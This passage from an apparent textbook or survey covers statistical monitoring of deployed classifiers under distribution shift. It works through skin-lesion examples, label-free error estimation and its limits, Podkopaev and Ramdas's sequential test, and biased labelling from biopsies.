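In fact, the identity sometimes allows a monitor to estimate lost accuracy without new labels. Under covariate shift, the frequency of a case changes only because the frequency of its input does. If $e(x)$ is the model's error rate at input $x$, the identity becomes

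$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[(r(x)-1)\,e(x)\big].$$

The developer can estimate $e(x)$ from old labelled data and $r(x)$ from unlabelled data. In the example with hair across the lesion, clinic B only has to count the photographs with hair. Their share has doubled from 10% to 20%, and the classifier gets all of them wrong, so accuracy has fallen by 10 points.

This calculation fails if the new inputs lie where there were no training data. Two worlds can have identical training data and identical new inputs, yet the boundary in the plane continues straight in one and bends just beyond the training points in the other. The model keeps its accuracy in the first world and loses it in the second. A monitor without labels receives the same data in both, so it must raise an alarm in both or in neither, and it is wrong in one of them.

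A similar problem arises when the features leave out something that affects the diagnosis. If they encode only a lesion's darkness, the error rate for a given darkness can differ between clinics. In the earlier example, the classifier was always right about dark lesions at the first clinic and always wrong about them at the second. A monitor that receives only the features can't distinguish the two clinics, and neither can CALD or D3M if their features don't encode the border.

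Concept shift is a further obstacle, since even a monitor with access to the original images can't detect it without labels.

### Monitoring with some labels

With labels, a monitor can measure accuracy itself. Podkopaev and Ramdas begin with a labelled sample from the training distribution and compute $U$, an upper confidence limit on the model's original error rate. As labels for new inputs arrive, they compute a lower confidence limit $L_t$ on the current error rate after $t$ labels. The test raises an alarm when

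$$L_t > U + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the user's tolerance, as before.

An ordinary confidence limit is valid for one sample size chosen in advance. The test uses wider limits that hold at all sample sizes at once, so a clinic can check the result after every label. If $U$ and the whole sequence of lower limits each have a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The labels can arrive late or in batches, and the test needs no assumption about which kind of shift has occurred.

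Larger drops in accuracy take fewer labels to detect. Suppose a model was wrong on 10% of 10,000 original examples and the tolerance is 5 points. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit for a single sample size, gives $U = 11.4\%$, so $L_t$ must exceed 16.4%. This takes about 1,400 labels if the observed error rate is now 20%, and about 33 if it is 40%. Limits that allow continuous checking need more labels, although versions that adapt to the variance of the errors can reduce the increase.

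If the distribution may keep changing, the test tracks the average error rate since deployment, so a long period of good performance can delay an alarm. If the error rate is 10% for the first 10,000 cases and then jumps to 30%, the average doesn't pass 15% until about 3,300 more cases have arrived, even if the clinic labels all of them. To remedy this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every point in time and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. With so many tests, a false alarm will eventually occur, so the relevant measure becomes the average time until one does.

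Later methods are designed to use fewer labels. In the method of Zhang and colleagues, described earlier, a model supplies most of the labels. Nguyen and colleagues also mention MLDemon (2022), which uses labels collected from experts at intervals.

The labelled cases must also be representative. A clinic usually biopsies only suspicious lesions. If it uses the classifier to identify them, a melanoma classified as harmless may never receive a correct label. The measured error rate could then stay low while the number of missed cancers rises. To detect those errors, the clinic would need to follow up a random sample of the patients whose lesions were classified as harmless.
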